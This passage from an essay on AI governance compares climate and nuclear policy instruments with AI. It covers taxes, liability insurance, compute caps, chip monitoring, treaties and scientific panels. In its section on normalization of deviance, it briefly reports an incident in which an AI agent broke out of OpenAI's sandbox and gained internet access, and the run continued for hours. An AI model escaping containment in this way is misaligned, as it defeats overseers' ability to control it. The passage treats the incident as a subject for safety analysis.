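The contest is also uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer with a wide lead can take more precautions without falling behind. If American developers are hurrying because they fear China, the new chip rule should therefore make them slower and more careful as it takes effect.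 If they hurry just as much, they are probably responding to pressure from one another or from their investors.

### How routine pressure wears safety down

Sociologists who study disasters have found that organisations often take on risk without anyone deciding to. Race models miss this because they treat a company as a single player who decides how much risk to take.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied this research to AI companies. Its title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Managers sincerely believed that the shuttle was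 safe to fly.

Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms that produce such drift:

- **Production pressure:** schedules make every safety check look like an obstacle.
- **Prior success:** people treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** a warning gets lost between departments, although nobody hides it.
- **Weak oversight:** inspectors come to trust and depend on those they inspect.

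The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can start the process. When Airbus announced a more efficient aircraft, Boeing modified its old 737 because designing a new one would have taken longer. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, then gradually gave it more authority while letting it rely on a single sensor. Each change was judged acceptable, but two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that Boeing reassured regulators by citing the system's good record on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

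The other cases Barkett and colleagues chose did not involve a commercial race. NASA was behind its own launch schedule. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, operators had grown used to handling small faults informally. An AI company might therefore drift in the same way even without competitors, and an agreement among rivals would not necessarily stop the drift.

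OpenAI's accident in September has some of these features. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a staff member acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and nobody stopped it by hand for more than two hours. OpenAI reported confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI later had AI agents attack its own defences, they found weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the outside.

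Drift means that standards slip over time, as they did when NASA kept flying with damaged seals. A slow response alone is not drift. OpenAI's standards rose after each incident it disclosed. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could cut off a job within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their historical method is limited, because the well-documented disasters they chose can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Many airlines and power stations have worked under similar pressure for decades without a catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues prefer to study the hazards of particular systems in use, and reject the idea that AI is itself a looming disaster.

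Their work does suggest a risk to watch for in the companies' newest safeguard, evaluators who work inside an AI company with an employee's access. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and managers at the regulator overruled concerns raised by its engineers. Evaluators inside an AI company will see far more than an outsider could, but after a few years they may also come to see the company's habits as normal.

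## Which lessons of climate policy carry over to AI

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from climate and ozone policy, including taxes, trade penalties, scientific panels and framework treaties. Each relied on particular conditions. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, for example, worked partly because customs officers could recognise restricted goods such as refrigerators. To judge whether an instrument would work for AI, we need to know which conditions it relied on and whether they hold for AI.

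### Taxes

A carbon tax works because officials can measure the cause of the harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and a power company's fuel purchases show how many tonnes it emits.

Some harms from AI meet this condition. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of Ohio, where one utility told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Utilities already meter electricity, so a tax on it would be easy to collect, and it would reward companies for using less. But a company might move its computing to a place without the tax, as a steelmaker might move to avoid a carbon price.

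The danger of a catastrophe is much harder to tax. Two models can use the same amount of electricity in training and pose very different risks. A tax on computing power would also make safety tests more expensive. A tax proportional to the danger would require measuring it, which nobody can yet do reliably. If the danger rises steeply beyond some point, Weitzman's rule also favours a limit over a price.

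A tax on AI profits would not necessarily slow a race either. In the simplest race between two teams, where neither knew its own capability or its rival's, each chose a safety level of 0.5. If the government takes a fifth of the winner's prize, a team gains less by cutting corners but also loses less in a disaster. The two effects cancel, and the safety level stays at 0.5. If the government instead gives that fifth to the losing team, the gap between winning and losing narrows, and the same calculation gives a safety level of about 0.67. The chance of disaster falls from a half to a third.

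The American proposals that Faivre and Cen describe mostly resemble the first case, because the money would go to the public. Senator Bernie Sanders would tax large AI companies once, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly would have technology companies pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment.

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share the gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for oversight. For catastrophic risk, the third is probably the strongest, because money for inspectors helps even if the tax doesn't change what companies do. A tax also has a practical advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass one by a simple majority, whereas a minority of senators can block most other bills.

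### Liability and insurance

Courts have played a small part in climate policy, partly because nobody can trace a particular flood to one company's emissions. Lawsuits may work better for AI, since investigators could sometimes establish whose model helped cause a disaster. But as with the chemical plant, the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay.

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. A precaution costing $2 billion would halve that chance. This would reduce the expected damage to society by $2.5 billion (0.5% of $500 billion), so the developer ought to take the precaution. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by just $0.25 billion, and it does better to accept the risk.

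Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can see which precautions a company takes and sets its premium accordingly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. In the example, with that much cover, taking the precaution would save the developer another $0.1 billion in premiums, bringing the total saving to $0.35 billion, still far below the precaution's cost.

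Insurance works better for a small company and a smaller disaster. A start-up with $5 billion and a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage would not spend $60 million to halve the risk. It can lose at most $5 billion, so the precaution would save it only $25 million on average. If it had to insure the full $20 billion, the precaution would lower its premium by $100 million, so the start-up would pay for it.

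Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium based on the risk of damage beyond what insurers can cover, which would in effect be a Pigouvian tax. In the first example, taking the precaution would lower the developer's premium on the remaining $430 billion by $2.15 billion, enough to make the precaution worthwhile. But the government would have to estimate the risk, which is also the difficulty with setting a tax.

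Trout examined AI developers' finances in 2025 and found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each easily pay $20 billion, while many start-ups probably could not. He concluded, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay the damages a court awards, was not the industry's main problem. His conclusion holds only for damage of about that size, since a disaster costing trillions would exceed the net assets of any of these companies.

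Trout was more concerned about the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that each company underfunds because its rivals benefit too. A single insurer covering all the leading developers would have no stake in which of them won, and it would gain from research that made them all safer. American car insurers, for instance, jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. He would therefore require developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialised insurer that they might own together.

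The evidence on insurance as a form of regulation is mixed. Trout cites a study of oil and gas drilling in which compulsory insurance improved results. Critics such as the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research.

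### Choosing a limit

If neither a tax nor a lawsuit can put a price on a catastrophe, governments could set a limit instead. The Montreal Protocol limited the production of listed chemicals, which factories made by the tonne. For AI, the nearest equivalent to tonnes of chemicals is the number of computing operations a company uses to train a model.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for such limits, which spanned a ten-thousandfold range, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act uses the highest figure to identify models that may pose a systemic risk. In laboratory experiments, much less uncertainty about where a danger point lay was enough to destroy cooperation.

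But a treaty limit doesn't have to match the danger point. Governments negotiated the 1.5°C goal without knowing whether a catastrophe lay just beyond it, and the Montreal Protocol began with a round figure, a 50% cut. The students in the threshold experiments had only the disaster itself to deter them, so they had to know what point would trigger it. If other countries penalise anyone who crosses an agreed limit, a government has a reason to stay within it wherever the real danger lies. Limits can therefore carry over to AI, provided someone enforces them.

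A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because companies can do more with the same number of operations. Limits on emissions don't have this problem, since a tonne of carbon dioxide traps as much heat as it did in 1990. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 9 × 10²⁵ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in two years, and a limit that blocks it today could then allow it. Under one proposal in the review, governments would meet at least once a year to revise the limit. Some people think it may need revision every few months.

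Governments could instead limit what a model can do, as several companies already promise in their safety policies. But tests of dangerous abilities are unreliable, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that they cannot certify a system as safe. Anthropic found that passing a quick test for a dangerous ability does not prove that a model is dangerous. The researcher Luca Righetti would therefore prefer tests that nobody could dismiss, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe, as other high-risk industries must, though they accept that developers cannot yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions.

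Scholefield and colleagues combine the two approaches. If a model exceeded a limit on computing power, auditors would examine the model and the company's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could then halt the model's development. The proposal uses computing power only to select models for audit, which is a more modest use than measuring their danger.

### Monitoring chips and emissions

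A limit is useful only if others can see who breaks it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found proposals in many of them to monitor advanced chips much as inspectors monitor uranium. Chips are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and training a leading model takes large numbers of them. In these respects, chips resemble CFCs more than carbon dioxide.

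Hidden AI chips are harder to find than nuclear material or gas emissions, because they give off neither radiation nor a gas that a weather station could detect hundreds of kilometres away. An inspector who finds them must also work out what they are computing, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. Once a model exists, someone can copy it and run it elsewhere. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI treaties, nevertheless thinks governments could reduce these problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have coped with, if they focus on hardware and develop verification methods early.

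Monitoring also has to be faster for AI than for emissions. Scientists reported the illegal rise in CFC-11 emissions about six years after it began, and there was still time to stop it. A company could finish training a model within months, so inspectors would need to detect a violation while it was happening.

### Trade penalties

Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify countries that enforce agreed safety standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with all others. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace," member countries would share the benefits of AI and deny chips to outsiders. Both plans resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade measures and Nordhaus's climate club.

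Chips suit this approach because they are physical goods that pass through customs. AI services are delivered online, and a customs officer cannot tell which model wrote a piece of software, just as officers could not tell which circuit boards had been made with CFCs.

The penalty must also matter to the countries that the agreement needs most. China and the United States lead in AI, so a club run by either would have to bring in the other. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, but this would encourage China to join an agreement only if it believed that joining would end the restrictions, not if it thought their purpose was to keep it behind.

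Chinese experts have raised a related objection. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), produced for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference by a programme with Chinese and British leaders, argues that export controls leave less room for cooperation and have failed to stop AI from spreading. There is a nuclear precedent in the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

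### How an agreement should end

Anyone who signs a limit on AI will want to know when it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks for guidance on this in eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment. None of them specifies the conditions under which its work would be complete. Most of their exit terms cover countries that want to leave early, and the table gives six examples.

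| Treaty | Exit terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years' notice after a minimum term of about 14 years | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | "Extraordinary events" | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many members do not recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | "Extraordinary events" | The United States left in 2002 |
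| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | "Extraordinary events", three months' notice | Nobody has left, but members accuse one another of cheating |
| START, on nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years, then possible extension; six months' notice to leave early | Later treaties replaced it, and the last has expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year's notice, once it has been in force for three years | The United States left, returned and left again |

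Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used to train any one model. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would cover loss of control over AI, its misuse by criminals or terrorists, and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on these conditions by then, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it lapse. Any country could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

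The plan reverses the order followed in ozone policy. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, which preceded the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to study the problem and left the limits for later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, so he would impose the limit first and settle the terms for relaxing it later.

Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months because the fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about that time. He worries that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and four months would give members just enough time to respond. The period is short compared with those in most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

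Finke accepts that a fixed term has a serious drawback. Companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race. An extension also requires agreement, so a government that wanted the cap to end could refuse to extend it.

Withdrawal matters more for AI agreements than for climate agreements. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement saves the cost of cutting emissions, but one that leaves an AI agreement might win the race that the agreement was slowing. This suggests penalizing withdrawal, for example by ending access to other members' chips and markets. But governments that fear being trapped may never sign, so Finke ranks the freedom to leave above everything except measuring the risk accurately.

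### A scientific panel

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its scientists assess published research rather than conducting new studies, while governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. A government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it later. But this process is slow. Each round of reports takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares this arrangement with newer ones for biodiversity and AI.

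AI now has two international assessments. The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which first appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026. The UN panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

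The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for their first UN dialogue on AI governance. Bengio's co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Even so, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do. The report also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence but may find it too late to act once the evidence is clear. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

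The panel's annual schedule suits AI better than the IPCC's schedule would, but governments have less of a stake in the panel's results. Developing countries wanted a modest role in guiding it, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries and wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, warns that governments may ignore a panel that is too isolated from them.

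The panel also has weaker evidence to draw on. Climate scientists publish their measurements for anyone to check, while the companies that build the most capable AI models keep much of what they know about them private. Oweke adds that industry funds a great deal of AI research, and that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

A scientific panel on AI can narrow disagreement over the facts, but it cannot remove anyone's incentive to race. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that governments still find it hard to act on climate change, although the science is fairly clear. Governments also did not wait for scientific agreement before they began. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, recalls that Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, urged countries at the first annual climate conference in 1995 to seek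 common ground despite their differences. Perlo dates a very strong scientific consensus to 2001, four years after governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol.

### Building global institutions

The UN climate convention of 1992 set a broad goal and left binding targets to later protocols. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend a framework treaty of this kind for AI, because it could start before governments agree on details. They would list the planned protocols and their deadlines from the start, so that the treaty would not remain a statement of good intentions. Perlo's account of the climate talks shows why deadlines matter, since governments needed 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement.

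Other proposals go further. Scholefield and colleagues describe several in which only an international laboratory would be allowed to build the most powerful models. This would end the race among companies, but governments would have to give up more control over a technology than they ever have. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the World Internet Conference wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests managing AI as a global commons along Ostrom's lines, with many overlapping authorities and no single one in charge.

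Chesterman doubts that the problem with AI governance is poor design. In his view, people who write about what "we" should do about AI overlook who would do it. States control markets and chips, while a few companies decide what to build and when to release it, and neither group has much incentive to act in everyone's interest. When governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, they had little interest in ambitious measures and even less money for them. He may be right about the incentives, but several climate instruments were designed to change incentives, so his objection is stronger against new committees than against trade penalties.

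### Winning support at home

Climate policies have lasted longest when powerful groups could profit from them, as DuPont could from CFC substitutes. Perlo adds that treaties also need domestic support, citing Kyoto, where negotiators exempted China from binding cuts and misjudged how badly American politicians would react.

AI safety has some potential supporters of this kind. Companies that test and audit models would gain from mandatory audits. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes lobbied for stricter regulation of the activities they insure. People near data centres, artists whose work was used to train models, and workers who fear for their jobs also have reasons to want controls. Faivre and Cen suggest spending tax revenue on such groups, though Canada's carbon rebates show that payments do not guarantee support.

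These groups also want different things. Cheaper electricity might satisfy a data centre's neighbours without reducing catastrophic risk. Ohio, for example, now protects households from higher bills by making large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

The closest equivalent to DuPont would be a developer that could sell a safer kind of AI and profit from a ban on the more dangerous kind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to available alternatives, scientific consensus, and help for countries that would lose out. Some researchers hope to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, but Finke reports that many developers consider this unachievable. Until someone succeeds, no large company has DuPont's reason to start supporting a ban.

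### How similar are the two problems?

The table compares climate change and advanced AI as problems for policy.

| Feature | Climate change | Advanced AI | For cooperation, AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Damage builds up over decades | Capabilities can change within months | Harder |
| Number of actors | Nearly 200 governments and billions of emitters | A few leading developers, mostly in two countries | Easier |
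| Rivalry over a prize | One country's emission cuts take no prize from others | The leader may win a large market or a military advantage | Harder |
| Private benefits of restraint | Cleaner air, and often cheaper power | Fewer accidents and lawsuits, and perhaps survival | Uncertain |
| Reversibility | Warming lasts for centuries, but later cuts still limit it | Developers can fix many faults, but perhaps not a loss of control | Harder in the worst cases |
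| Scientific agreement | Strong on the cause, weaker on tipping points | Weak on how large and how near the worst dangers are | Harder |

The small number of actors is AI policy's main advantage over climate policy, and it is a large one. The UN panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most frontier development. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, describes AI as involving more diverse actors than climate change. This is true of the people who use and adapt AI, but much less true of the companies that can train the most capable models. The advantage may shrink as better algorithms let smaller developers catch up.

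The private benefits of restraint are the hardest to judge. A government knows that closing a coal plant will clean its own air, whereas a developer has to guess how dangerous its own and its rivals' systems are.

### Those who think the comparison misleads

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), argues that climate change gives false hope as a model for AI. Overfishing and climate change, it argues, start as prisoners' dilemmas but become coordination games as the damage grows and countries deal with each other repeatedly. According to the post, the same shift does not happen with AI, because using AI does not deplete it, the first to succeed may win permanently, and rivals cannot see each other's safety failures.

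Worsening climate damage cannot be relied on to make countries cooperate. In the simplest treaty model, greater damage did not increase the number of countries that cooperated, and in experiments, groups that suffered losses along the way did no better at preventing the final disaster. The falling cost of solar power has probably changed governments' incentives more than rising damage has.

The post may also be too pessimistic about AI, as it partly concedes. Suppose mutual caution is worth 60 to each of two rivals. If only one races, it wins 100, unless it loses control of its AI and both get nothing. Racing against a cautious rival then has a higher expected value than caution only if the chance of losing control is below 40%. Above that, each prefers caution as long as it expects the other to be cautious too, and the dilemma becomes a coordination game. Evidence that powerful systems are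 hard to control could therefore do for AI what, according to the blog, visible damage is likely to do for the climate. But both rivals would have to believe it, and a developer that thinks it is more careful than the rest may not.

Other writers prefer nuclear weapons as a precedent, because they also combined enormous danger with competition for military advantage. Hatz lists the usual objections to this comparison, which are that AI has many peaceful uses, consists largely of software, develops quickly and belongs mostly to private companies. No event has yet created agreement about AI's dangers the way the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Another objection, from the blog post, is that a country can deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, but a country that loses a race for superintelligence may have no way to respond.

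Aviation is the more hopeful precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common safety standards, and airlines have a strong reason to meet them because they need permission to land abroad. Like the oil tanker standard, this is a coordination game that most countries have solved. The industry also learns from investigations of every major crash. The same method could suit ordinary AI failures, but it would teach little after a failure that destroyed the whole industry.

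Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects studies of aviation, nuclear, climate and financial institutions. It concludes that asking which of their functions AI governance needs is more useful than asking which institution it should copy. AI governance might take common standards from aviation, inspections from nuclear policy and scientific assessment from the IPCC. Microsoft has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but the advice is sensible. Its weakness is that functions may depend on each other. Nuclear inspectors, for example, can visit power plants because a treaty obliges governments to admit them.

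### How much an analogy can prove

Hatz defends historical comparisons even when the cases differ greatly. By this argument, AI doesn't have to resemble nuclear weapons or greenhouse gases for comparisons with them to be useful. Comparisons provide concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a new problem. They also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss and help people avoid repeating past mistakes.

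Predicting how AI policy will turn out requires more than historical precedents. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that history does not show what would have happened otherwise, and other scholars whom Hatz cites stress that each precedent is a sample of one. People also choose precedents that suit them, citing the Montreal Protocol to argue for a treaty or the Kyoto Protocol to argue that treaties are useless.

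A single case can still disprove a claim that something is impossible. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can agree to ban a profitable product before they are certain of the harm, but it gives almost no evidence of how likely they are to do so for AI.

A precedent is stronger evidence when other evidence explains why it worked. Theory explains how a trade penalty like the Montreal Protocol's can hold an agreement together, so it is reasonable to expect a penalty to help with AI if governments can detect violations and outsiders need what members sell. Climate history can't show whether those conditions hold, because that depends on chips, inspections and Chinese industry.
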